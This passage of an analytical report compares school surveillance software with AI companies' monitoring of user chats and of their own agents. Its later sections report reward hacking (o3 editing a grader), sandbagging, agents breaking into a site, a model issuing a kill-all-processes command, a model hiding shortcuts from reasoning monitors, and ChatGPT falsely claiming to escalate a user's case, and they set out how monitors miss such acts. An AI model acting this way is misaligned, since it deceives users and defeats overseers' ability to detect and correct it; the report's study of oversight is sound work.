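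Telling students more about monitoring could lead more of them to stay silent, because they can't react to monitoring they don't know about. But secrecy is a poor way to avoid this problem. Students in Lawrence worked out what the software did by comparing files, and they trusted the district less afterward. A student who wants a counselor to notice her also has to know somebody is reading. A useful notice would fit on one page and list which accounts the software scans, at what hours, who reads the alerts, and when the school tells parents or the police. A student who assumes every teacher reads everything might then hold back less.

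Consent is harder to offer. Tim Reiland, a father in Owasso, Oklahoma, asked his children's school district to let them opt out of Gaggle, and it refused. An opt-out would respect families' wishes, but parents who are part of a child's problem could use it to end the monitoring. It would also be of little use to a student with no other computer unless she could keep using the school's laptop.

Limits on when schools monitor and which devices they monitor have the most evidence behind them, but the evidence is about students' comfort, not their behavior. In 2022, 71% of students were comfortable with their school monitoring school devices during school hours, but only 30% with monitoring at all times. For personal devices, the figures were 54% and 29%.

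Students would have to become much more candid to make up for the lost hours. If a third of real cases occur outside the school day, daytime monitoring in the hypothetical district would find about 10.7 students at risk if none were silent. Round-the-clock monitoring with 40% of them silent would find 9.6. Daytime monitoring would therefore find more students only if it cut the silent share from 40% to below 10%. It might still be the better choice for other reasons, such as fewer police visits at night.

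Keeping data for only a short time limits the damage from a leak. Student Privacy Compass distinguishes systems that keep only the content they flag from those that keep everything they scan, including a log of each student's browsing. A district could choose the first kind and delete the text of dismissed alerts after, say, 60 days, while keeping counts of alerts and outcomes so an auditor could still check for errors. Students seldom know how long a vendor keeps their words, so a shorter limit probably won't change what they write unless it is stated in the notice.

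Confidential ways to get help would matter most to students who have already gone quiet. A school could exempt a list of crisis-line and health pages from scanning, let students book a counselor without typing a reason, and post phone numbers that work from any phone. Exempting those pages would mean fewer alerts, since GoGuardian's Beacon has a category for students looking for help. There is encouraging evidence that the 988 crisis line reduced youth suicides, but not that confidential help makes up for the silence that monitoring causes. Counselors must tell students plainly that they will break confidentiality if someone is in immediate danger.

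### A staggered rollout to measure the effect

A district about to buy monitoring software could find out whether students stop writing and seeking help by introducing it in some schools before others. Researchers would recruit 40 schools, collect a year of figures on both behaviors, then randomly choose 20 schools to start in September and 20 to start a year later. During that year, the later schools show what would have happened without monitoring. When they start, researchers can check whether the same change appears there. Researchers should measure changes from the day each school announces the software, since students react to what they believe about it.

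Alert counts can't serve as the outcome, because the later schools have none in the first year and because silence distorts them. The researchers would need three other sources:

- Counselors' appointment books, for the number of students who asked for help on their own.
- Total visits to a fixed list of health and crisis pages. The web filter that each school already runs could count these without recording names.
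- An anonymous questionnaire each term, on whether students had thought about suicide, wanted help but not asked for it, or switched devices to avoid the school.

The questionnaire lets researchers tell whether students are recovering or have only stopped speaking up. If as many students as before report suicidal thoughts but fewer ask for help, the school has a problem that its alerts wouldn't reveal. Requests in the appointment books could also fall because the software led counselors to some students before they asked. Researchers should therefore count every student a counselor saw, whether the student asked for help or the software flagged them, and give the most weight to students who wanted help and didn't get it.

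This trial could be far smaller than one that counts deaths. Suppose 10% of students ask a counselor for help in a normal year, and monitoring lowers that to 8%. If students in different schools were equally likely to ask, the trial would need about 3,200 students in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting the drop. But students in the same school tend to resemble one another. With 800 students per school and a modest similarity between them (an intraclass correlation of 0.005), the trial would need about 16,000 students, or 20 schools, in each group.

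Recruiting schools may be harder than running the trial, since about nine in ten teachers say their schools already monitor students. Researchers could instead take schools that already monitor and randomly choose which ones are first to stop monitoring at night or switch to the one-page notice. Students may take months to believe that the school has stopped reading what they write, especially in a district that has broken a promise before, so this trial should run for at least a full school year.

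## Applying the lessons to people who use AI assistants

Companies that run AI assistants face many of the same decisions as schools that use monitoring software, but for far more people, and they know little about most of them. OpenAI says ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, according to *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, a product review by the Youth AI Safety Institute, which is part of the children's media group Common Sense Media.

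### How OpenAI finds and reviews dangerous chats

In early 2025, OpenAI's investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material. They did not yet search conversations for signs of self-harm or distress, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. That August, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) described a small team that read the conversations of users who seemed to be planning to harm others. The team could ban accounts, and the company could refer cases to the police.

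OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the process in more detail. Automated systems scan what users write and how they behave, using tools that include classifiers (programs that sort text into categories), reasoning models, blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known illegal material. Trained reviewers then examine the flagged content, the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's behavior over time. They can dismiss the flag, find a violation or pass the case on for closer review. If OpenAI decides that a violation warrants a ban, it closes the account, bans the user's other accounts and tries to stop the user from opening new ones. Users can appeal.

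A small number of cases go to a deeper investigation, which rates the overall risk against structured criteria. OpenAI tells the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

An OpenAI reviewer can see more than a Gaggle contractor, who often had 12 seconds to review a snippet. But no counselor can then find the user and ask what she meant, so OpenAI's staff must usually decide from the text alone.

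In October 2026, OpenAI announced two milder responses to use alongside bans and referrals. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically if someone seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. If the software misjudges a novelist, a pause would do much less harm than a ban.

### Self-harm, parents and trusted contacts

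OpenAI said in a 2025 post that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, because conversations with ChatGPT are so private. Its 2026 description also limits police referrals to cases of harm to others. Many schools, by contrast, send after-hours alerts straight to the police. OpenAI's policy spares its users mistaken police visits and involuntary psychiatric examinations, but someone in danger who lives alone may get no help beyond what ChatGPT writes.

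The policy affects many people. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users, or 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Another 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. These figures depend on what people type and how OpenAI classifies it, so the number of users in danger could be higher or lower. The weekly figures also can't be added up over a year, because the same person may appear in many weeks.

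If a teenager's account is linked to a parent's, OpenAI may notify the parent when its system and human reviewers detect signs of acute distress. The parent gets only the information needed to keep the teenager safe and can't read the conversation. Since July 2026, OpenAI has also alerted parents with linked accounts if it deactivates their teenager's account over violence.

The alerts may not work as parents expect. Testers from the Youth AI Safety Institute explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new linked accounts, and no parent received an alert. Alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. With no alerts from 12 accounts, the true alert rate for similar accounts is probably below about 22%. The institute infers that the system depends more on accumulated history than on the severity of a message.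 That would reduce false alarms from a single dark joke, but it would miss a teenager who first opens an account during a crisis. The institute takes money from some of the companies whose products it tests, though it says it controls its own findings.

Teenagers who register as adults may not get these protections. OpenAI uses software to estimate users' ages, but in repeated tests over many days it never moved accounts the institute had registered as adults to the teen version, even after testers said they were 13.

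In May 2026, Android Authority (2026) reported the launch of Trusted Contact, which lets adults who use ChatGPT choose another adult whom it can alert if it detects a serious risk of self-harm. The contact has a week to accept the invitation, according to IT Brief New Zealand. When ChatGPT detects such a risk, it first tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to start the conversation. A trained person reviews every notification before it is sent, and OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* gives a target of under one hour for that review.

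This design avoids several problems that schools have had. The user consents in advance, can pick a friend instead of a parent, and hears about the alert before anyone else does. The main weakness is that it helps only people who set it up before a crisis, and those with nobody to name may need it most. The warning could also lead some users to deny what they wrote or stop writing.

### Tumbler Ridge

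In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026) reports that about a dozen employees reviewed her conversations, which described scenarios involving gun violence. Some saw an imminent risk of serious harm and recommended telling the Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided the case didn't meet their threshold. OpenAI banned the account and told nobody outside the company.

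On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home, then an education assistant and five students at the local secondary school. She injured 27 other people and killed herself. The public learned of the earlier ban later that month from reports such as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister on February 26. She wrote that in June 2025 reviewers had not identified "credible and imminent planning". She added that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, so that it could refer a user who had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and that it would have referred the account under the new criteria. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized to the town in April for not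 alerting the police.

The word "imminent" matters because the attack came eight months after the ban. A rule that requires imminent danger will exclude people who are still months from acting, even if reviewers are right to worry about them. A school can handle such a case by having a counselor see the student every week. Beyond the chat itself, OpenAI could only ban the account or call the police.

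The ban may also have made Van Rootselaar harder to monitor. She used a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police released her name, even though it had a system to catch banned users who return. A company that bans a potentially violent user without telling anyone should assume that the user may continue somewhere the company can't see.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had brought in experts to refine its criteria "several months ago", so the company appears to have begun loosening them before the killings. If so, reviewing the accounts it had banned but not referred under the stricter criteria might have led it to refer Van Rootselaar's in time. A company that lowers its threshold should review past cases that fell just short of the old one.

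### An arrest in Florida

Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, has also reported a user to the police. Early one Saturday in 2026, a 30-year-old woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, told Claude that she would shoot up the county sheriff's office. The next night she wrote that she had a new gun. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026), which draws on news reports of her arrest record, reports that Anthropic's automated monitoring flagged the messages, a human team read them, and the company told law enforcement. Deputies arrested her at home, and she faced a felony charge. The sheriff said she had told investigators that she used Claude as a diary.

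Six weeks earlier, a user in San Francisco had told Claude that he had bought a rifle and that his target was Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He wrote on a Friday afternoon, and Anthropic notified the police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday. The man said he had been joking, and as of September 4 he had not been arrested or charged. If he had meant it, he would have had the whole weekend to act. Schools have the same problem when alerts arrive after staff have gone home.

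Brinsa, a commentator on chatbots, complains that Anthropic's policies describe what the company may do but not who decides, how fast or against what threshold. He doesn't argue that Anthropic should have stayed silent in either case. OpenAI publishes somewhat more than Anthropic, since it states a standard for referrals and has released one quarterly count.

Microsoft also has contractors review prompts and uploaded images from its Copilot assistant, according to internal documents described in *Humans Are Reading Copilot Prompts* (Cox, 2026). *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports that people read some ChatGPT prompts to improve OpenAI's models. A user who worries about strangers reading a confession therefore has to consider these reviewers as well as the safety team.

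### Why two outcomes cannot set a threshold

Tumbler Ridge and the Florida arrest are not enough to decide where OpenAI's threshold should be, even though the first seems to suggest that it was too high and the second seems to show that a lower one works.

To choose a threshold, a company has to know how many accounts like Van Rootselaar's it sees and how many of their owners go on to attack someone. Suppose 1,000 accounts a year look about as worrying as hers did. As in the school example, a police visit does 20 units of harm to someone who poses no danger, and stopping an attack prevents 2,000 units. The table assumes that a visit always stops the attack.

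| | If 1 of the 1,000 would attack | If 50 of the 1,000 would attack |
|---|---|---|
| Precision of referring all 1,000 | 0.1% | 5% |
| Harm prevented | 2,000 | 100,000 |
| Harm caused | 19,980 | 19,000 |
| Net benefit | −17,980 | 81,000 |

Referring everyone does far more harm than good in the first column, and the reverse in the second. One killing by someone the company didn't refer is consistent with both columns. A mass shooting could easily count for more than 2,000 units, which would favor referral. But police who visit months ahead may find nothing they can act on, which would count against it.

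We can learn even less from the Florida case about where to set the threshold for flagging. The woman named a target and said she had a weapon, so her messages would probably have met even a strict standard. Her arrest also doesn't establish that she would have attacked anyone, because there would have been no shooting whether the deputies prevented one or she was only venting.

These two cases are also public because of how they ended. Reporters don't hear about the user whose account a company banned over a violent short story, or the one officers questioned and left alone. A company would learn more by following a random sample of the accounts it considered referring but didn't. If an outside team matched 3,000 of them to court records and found no attacks within a year, the rate would probably be below 0.1%. Matching the records would seriously intrude on users the company had decided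 not to report, so the team would need to return only totals.

### What a count of 200 referrals leaves out

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 and said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots. That is about 15 a week, or one a week for every 65 million weekly users. Rijo points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) that the company didn't say which countries received the referrals, what kinds of threat they involved, how many led to arrests or how the total compared with earlier quarters.

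Readers would also need to know how many flags the staff reviewed and how often they were wrong. Two very different systems could produce the same number of referrals:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Referrals | 200 | 200 |
| Real plots among the referrals | 120 | 10 |
| Real plots among the flags that reviewers dismissed | 5 | 100 |
| Precision of referrals | 60% | 5% |
| Share of flagged plots that reviewers referred | 96% | 9% |

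OpenAI linked to two news reports to support its claim. One was about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil who allegedly wrote to ChatGPT for two months about attacking the police and killing his son, who was eight. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released on August 13 with an electronic bracelet and an order not to approach his son. He must therefore have been detained around June 20, so his case can't be one of the referrals from July to September. The other was about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida.

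The farmer denies guilt through his lawyer, who says OpenAI gave investigators only what the man typed, not ChatGPT's replies. Those replies could matter because a violent sentence means something different if the assistant had just suggested it as a line of dialogue, just as the teasing before the Tennessee student's joke helped explain what she wrote.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 government requests for user content and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026. Governments initiated these requests, so the counts don't supply the missing information about OpenAI's own referrals to the police. The company has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027. Each report should include the numbers of flags reviewed and bans overturned on appeal, the longest time an urgent case waited, and what the police concluded about each referral.

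### Staffing review for a billion users

Suppose a service with a billion weekly users flags 0.1% of them each week, and a reviewer spends five minutes on each flag. Reviewing those million flags would take about 83,000 hours a week, which would require 2,080 full-time reviewers working without breaks.

| Share of users flagged each week | Time per flag | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5 minutes | 2,080 |
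| 0.1% | 12 seconds (the old pace at Gaggle) | 83 |
| 0.15% (OpenAI's estimate for suicidal planning) | 5 minutes | 3,130 |
| 0.01% | 5 minutes | 208 |
| 0.01% | 30 minutes | 1,250 |

Reviewers would find nothing in most of what they read. If 200 of the billion users were preparing serious violence that week and the software flagged 80% of them, reviewers would see one real case in about 6,250 flags. People also miss a larger share of real cases when they are that rare.

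OpenAI appears to have far too few reviewers for the number of flags. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes "a tiny group" that can't keep up with the disturbing material among millions of messages. One worker, Sarah, felt as though she read people's diaries for a living. OpenAI's 2026 description of its process gives neither the number of reviewers nor how long flags wait. The one-hour target for trusted contacts is useful only if enough reviewers work at night to meet it.

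A large team would be affordable. At $15 an hour, 2,080 reviewers would cost about $65 million a year, or 6.5 cents per user. At $50 an hour, which might attract people with clinical training, they would cost about 22 cents per user.

Fully automated review would need fewer people and expose fewer conversations to strangers. OpenAI plans to encrypt users' chats so that even the company can't read them. Automated systems would pass only critical risks, such as threats to someone's life, to a small vetted team. But staff might then be unable to read a random sample of unflagged chats to estimate how many cases the systems miss. OpenAI could ask some users to volunteer their chats for this purpose, though people with something to hide would be unlikely to agree.

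### What an assistant can do that a school monitor can't

An AI company may not know a user's real name, age or country, and a referral can pass through several agencies before it reaches someone near the user, as it did in Brazil. The same words are weaker evidence for an AI company than for a school because the company has no teacher or counselor who knows the user. It also has fewer ways to check them before it calls the police.

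People may also tell an assistant far more than they type into a school search box. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports on the death of Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst who confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, parents or best friend. Such conversations give a company a chance to notice danger that nobody else can see, but they also make any unnecessary reading, leak or mistaken referral more harmful.

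An assistant has a big advantage in that it can respond at once and ask what the user meant. If ChatGPT asks whether someone is all right, or shows them a crisis line, when they are only writing a song, they lose a few seconds. Companies should choose milder responses when they are less certain, so an assistant can offer this kind of help even when too many of its flags are false to justify sending the police.

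It is less clear how well assistants use this advantage. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to direct suicidal users to crisis lines, but acknowledged in 2025 that its safeguards can weaken over long conversations. ChatGPT might give a hotline number at first, then give an answer that breaks its rules many messages later. The company has since added summaries that carry warning signs from one chat into later ones. In OpenAI's own tests, safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of possible harm to others. But in the institute's tests of the teen version, ChatGPT missed more than one in four crisis referrals that the testers thought were warranted. If 0.15% of a billion users showed signs of suicidal planning each week, even a 1% failure rate would leave 15,000 people a week without a referral.

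An assistant can also promise help that isn't coming. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analyzes more than a million words of conversations between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks. ChatGPT had spent weeks convincing Brooks that the world's fate was in his hands. When he tried to report the problem, ChatGPT falsely told him that it would escalate the conversation for review by OpenAI and that his distress had set off an internal flag. A suicidal user who believed such a promise might wait for someone to step in.

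Adler also found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. The danger may come from the assistant's replies, so a company that scans only its users' messages would miss part of it.

Some students now have both kinds of monitoring at once. GoGuardian's Beacon covers popular AI chat sites, so if a student tells ChatGPT on a school laptop that she wants to die, Beacon may alert her counselor while OpenAI considers whether to notify her parents. OpenAI would not share her words with her parents, but the school may have a screenshot and could send it to them. A district that monitors chatbots needs to decide whether it will also withhold students' words from parents.

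### Unequal flagging and silence among chatbot users

Little public evidence shows whether AI companies flag some groups of users more than others. OpenAI's 2026 description of its monitoring gives no error rates by language, dialect or any other characteristic. The studies of dialect and identity words described earlier give companies a reason to check. So does the small test in which one model missed more high-risk crisis calls in Arabic than another model missed in English translation. A company could run the matched-sentence test in several languages as well as dialects.

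The evidence on self-censorship is just as thin. According to Al-Sibai, many people were angry when OpenAI disclosed in August 2025 that it scanned chats and might report users to the police, but they didn't necessarily censor themselves. OpenAI could learn more by running a classifier over a sample of its conversations from before and after the announcement and checking whether the share with suicidal or violent content dropped suddenly, much as Penney did with Wikipedia. It would need to use the same classifier throughout, because otherwise a change in the software could look like a change in what people write.

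Users who stop confiding in an assistant have more alternatives than most students. They can switch to a rival assistant or run a freely available model on their own computers, where no company monitors them. A person planning an attack has the strongest reason to do this, so stricter monitoring could drive away some of the people it is meant to find while still flagging novelists and people who are venting.

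### Whether the law should require reports

California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, deals with suicide but not with threats to others. It requires companies that operate "companion chatbots" to have a published protocol for responding to suicidal users that includes referring them to crisis services. From July 2027, they must also tell the state each year how many referrals they made. The law doesn't require them to contact the police or a user's family. It defines a companion chatbot partly by its ability to meet a user's social needs, and whether that covers a general assistant may depend on how people use it.

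As of April 2026, Canada had no law requiring AI companies to report threats, according to The Next Web. A bill before Parliament would give the police more power to obtain data from foreign companies, but it wouldn't require companies to report threats themselves. A government task force was due to make its first recommendations on reporting that summer. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, has said that OpenAI's voluntary changes don't go far enough.

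The Tumbler Ridge case is the best argument for a legal duty. Employees who had read the conversations wanted to tell the police, and executives who had a business to protect could overrule them. OpenAI can also reverse its new criteria at any time. A common rule would make companies treat similar threats alike and would protect employees who report them. Therapists in California already have such a duty. If a patient makes a serious threat against an identifiable person, the therapist must take reasonable steps to protect that person.

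A therapist has met the patient and can ask questions, whereas a company's reviewer has only a transcript. A company that faces penalties only for failing to report a user who later kills someone would have the same reason as Tennessee's schools to report when in doubt. Suppose a company makes 200 referrals a quarter and half involve real plots. If a broad law raised that to 20,000 referrals, 150 of them real, the police would learn of 50 more plots but also receive reports on 19,750 more harmless people. Only about one in 400 of the additional referrals would be real, well below the 1% that justified sending the police in the school example. The police might also take longer to reach the 100 real cases they would have heard about anyway.

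US federal law offers a partial precedent, because it requires online companies to report child sexual abuse material that they find. OpenAI made 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026. This broad duty is workable because the images are illegal whatever the uploader intended. A duty to report threats would be harder to apply, since a violent sentence may be a plan, a joke or a line from a novel. The law also doesn't require companies to search for the material. If a law on threats worked the same way, a company could reduce its legal risk by searching less.

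A narrower law could avoid some of these problems. It could require a report only when a trained reviewer concludes that a user has made a serious threat against identifiable people or a particular place. It could also require executives to give a written reason for overruling the reviewer. Such a law still might not have covered Van Rootselaar, since the public doesn't know whether her conversations named a target.

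Legislators have a stronger case for requiring companies to publish how many threats they review, how many they refer to the police and how many turn out to be real. Nobody can choose a sensible reporting rule without these numbers. Companies can't find out on their own which threats were real, so the law should also require the police to tell them what happened after each referral.

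## Applying the lessons to AI systems under monitoring

AI companies also monitor their own AI systems, particularly agents that write code, run commands and use other software. The company is checking the AI's conduct, not the user's, so some lessons from schools apply directly and others need changing.

### One session, from agent to reviewer

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a program to solve a coding contest problem. The grading software used the same code library as o3, and o3 edited the grading function so that every submission would pass. It also described the trick in its written reasoning, the text a model produces as it works toward an answer. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, gave records of runs like this one to several AI models, and every model agreed with METR's human reviewers that o3 had cheated.

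In routine AI monitoring, a company records an AI agent's instructions, the commands it runs, the files it changes and usually its written reasoning. A second model reads the record and scores it against a description of misconduct. If the score passes a threshold, the system can pause the agent, start a closer investigation or alert a person.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers. The first consists of activation probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its words. The next three are a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. People respond at the end.

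Checking one action at a time isn't enough for long sessions, because every step can look acceptable while the whole sequence does something nobody approved. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. It took unwanted actions that OpenAI hadn't anticipated in its tests, so the company paused access and built a monitor that reads the whole session while it is in progress. The monitor can stop the work and alert the user, who can let it continue if the alarm was false.

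A company has to define misconduct, just as a school has to define a real case. In one OpenAI session, every command had stopped responding, and the model issued an instruction to shut down every process it had permission to stop on that machine, but the instruction timed out. OpenAI's new safeguards missed the incident, which the company judged low-severity. Someone else might call it a clumsy repair, or a near miss that the monitor should have caught, and would calculate a different sensitivity for the monitor from the same records.

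### How much of the work a monitor reads

Starting July 21, 2026, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks inside OpenAI studying its internal monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) reports that METR estimated the monitoring covered roughly 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) adds that when the exercise began, OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results.

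Those findings describe the system on July 21, when OpenAI was still expanding it. OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra.

Gaps in coverage reduce a monitor's sensitivity, just as students' private phones do in school monitoring. If a monitor catches 90% of the misconduct in the sessions it reads but reads only 75% of sessions, it catches 67.5% of all misconduct. At 94% coverage, it catches about 85%. Both figures assume that misconduct is equally common in unmonitored sessions, but it could be more common there if those sessions run on unusual equipment or involve experimental models. A company that reports its monitor's sensitivity should therefore also report its coverage, and say whether that figure counts all agents or only some kinds of work.

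### Nine real alerts among a thousand

Suppose a company's agents run a million sessions a day and 10 of them are harmful. A monitor with 90% sensitivity and a 0.1% false positive rate flags nine of the 10, along with about 1,000 harmless sessions. Its precision is just under 1%. The false positive rate is a tenth of that in the hypothetical school district, but harmful sessions are 200 times rarer than at-risk students were.

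If a person needs half an hour to read each session, reviewing 1,009 alerts takes about 505 hours, which would require 63 people working eight-hour shifts every day. About one alert in 112 would be a real case, and people miss a larger share of real cases when cases are that rare, as the radiologists did with cancer.

The obvious remedy is a second monitor that reads only what the first one flags. Even if it has 95% sensitivity and a 2% false positive rate, how much it helps depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first.

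| | Real alerts a day | False alarms a day | Precision | Hours of human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor alone | 9 | about 1,000 | 0.9% | 505 |
| Second monitor added, errors independent | 8.6 | 20 | 30% | 14 |
| Second monitor added, repeats 30% of the first monitor's false alarms | 8.6 | 300 | 3% | 154 |

The company would need about 19 people to review everything if the errors are shared, compared with two if they are independent. Those 19 would still spend nearly all their time on harmless sessions.

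The company can't tell which of these situations it is in from the second monitor's 2% false positive rate. A test on ordinary sessions would give 2% either way, because the second monitor would raise about 20,000 false alarms across all million sessions, and sharing 300 of them with the first monitor would hardly affect the rate. The company has to test the second monitor on sessions that the first one wrongly flagged. If people have confirmed 500 such sessions and the second monitor flags 150 of them, the repeat rate is 30%, give or take 4 points.

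Some shared mistakes are hard to avoid. An engineer may ask an agent to search the company's code for leaked passwords, and the record will look like theft to any monitor without access to the request. Other shared mistakes come from using similar models. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) notes that developers often build monitors from their own internal models, so the agent and both its monitors may have been trained on much of the same data.

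Similar models may also miss the same cases. In the summer of 2026, METR investigated how a group of OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Hall and Thompson quote METR's warning that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models it used for the analysis, would often "uncritically adopt the perspective" of the agent it was reviewing. If the second monitor accepted the agent's own account in half of the nine real cases, only 4.5 of them would reach a person, no matter how well the monitor removed false alarms.

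In the same investigation, METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to analyze about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and a huge collection of files the agents had left behind. At that price, about $300 per transcript, investigating 29 alerts a day would cost about $9,000, investigating 309 would cost about $95,000, and investigating all million sessions would cost $300 million. A company therefore needs a cheap first layer of monitoring, and that layer limits how much misconduct the more expensive layers can find.

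### Error rates of AI auditors

The 0.1% false positive rate in this example is a demanding assumption. Hall and Thompson set their threshold at 5%. They repeated METR's tests with five models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8, on records that people had labeled for misconduct. The strongest models caught nearly all the reward hacking (cheating on a task to get a high score, as o3 did) and around 80% of the sandbagging (a model hiding what it can do).

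If 10 of a million sessions were harmful, a monitor with 80% sensitivity and a 5% false positive rate would raise about eight real alerts and 50,000 false ones. The records in the test came from difficult tasks, and ordinary sessions may be easier to clear. A company could also choose a stricter threshold and accept more misses, but it would need a very large test to measure the false positive rate at that threshold. Among 1,000 harmless sessions, a monitor with a 0.1% false positive rate would raise about one false alarm and a monitor with a 0.3% rate about three, a difference that chance could easily produce.

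Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested don't seem a feasible way to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misconduct is. That second use works because a company can correct a total for errors even when it can't tell which alerts are wrong:

true share = (share flagged − false positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false positive rate)

Suppose an auditor with 95% sensitivity and a 5% false positive rate flags 23% of a model's attempts at a coding test as cheating. The formula gives an estimated cheating rate of (0.23 − 0.05) ÷ (0.95 − 0.05), or 20%. A developer can compare this rate between two versions of a model without reading the attempts.

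The method does not work when misconduct is rare. In the example with a million sessions, a false positive rate of 0.101% instead of 0.1% would add 10 false alarms a day, which equals the number of harmful sessions. No realistic test could measure the false positive rate precisely enough to detect that difference. AI auditors are therefore well suited to finding out whether a model often cheats on tests, but not to estimating how often it does something disastrous.

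### Google's reasoning penalty

Monitors that read a model's written reasoning depend on the model continuing to write down what it is doing. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

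A monitor that read only the reasoning could have caught at most 89% of the shortcuts before the change and 64% afterwards. Anyone who counted its alerts would have seen a large improvement, even though the share of shortcuts it could catch had fallen.

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported that penalizing a model's "bad thoughts" did not stop most of the misbehavior and taught the model to hide its intent.

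It follows from how reinforcement learning works. A model attempts a task many times, the developer's software scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Suppose a successful attempt earns one point. Honest work succeeds 60% of the time and a shortcut always succeeds, but the model loses half a point if its reasoning mentions the shortcut.

| Attempt | Average score without the penalty | Average score with the penalty |
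|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Shortcut, mentioned in the reasoning | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If a model is penalized for mentioning a shortcut in its reasoning, taking the shortcut without mentioning it earns the highest score, so training favors that over both honest work and an open shortcut. Without the penalty, the model gains nothing by leaving the shortcut out. Penalizing the action itself, such as editing the grading function, would lower the score of both kinds of shortcut equally, as long as the check caught both.

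The fall in alerts is as ambiguous as in a school where students at risk go quiet. But Google could find out what happened by comparing what the model wrote with what it did.

The causes also differ. A student who holds back chooses what to leave out, and she may start writing again if she comes to trust a counselor. Google's penalty changed the model itself, which could happen even if the model had no information about being monitored. Clear notice and promises of confidentiality might help with students, but they would not reverse that change. Unlike a school, a developer can go back to a copy of the model saved before the penalty and train it again.

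Google gave the run as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. The rule is sensible but hard to follow completely, because a company can create the same pressure without a penalty. Suppose it trains ten versions of a model and releases the one with the fewest alerts. That version may have the fewest alerts because it misbehaves least, or only because it mentions its misbehavior least. The company should compare the versions on a measure that doesn't depend on the reasoning, such as hidden tests that a shortcut would fail.

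### Monitors that read internal activity

Written reasoning may become less informative even if nobody penalizes it. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The UK government's AI Security Institute warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops, and that the limits of many are poorly understood.

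Interpretability research offers another source of evidence, the numbers inside a model as it works, which people can examine even when the model writes nothing revealing. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that a clear internal signal accompanies reward hacking, and that probes can detect it using little enough compute to run in real time. Schools have no comparable way to read a student's thoughts once the student stops typing them.

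Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely and toward safety work that could produce results within 6 to 18 months. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text are now the basis for monitors that Anthropic runs in production. But according to Lindsey, as of December 2026 the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

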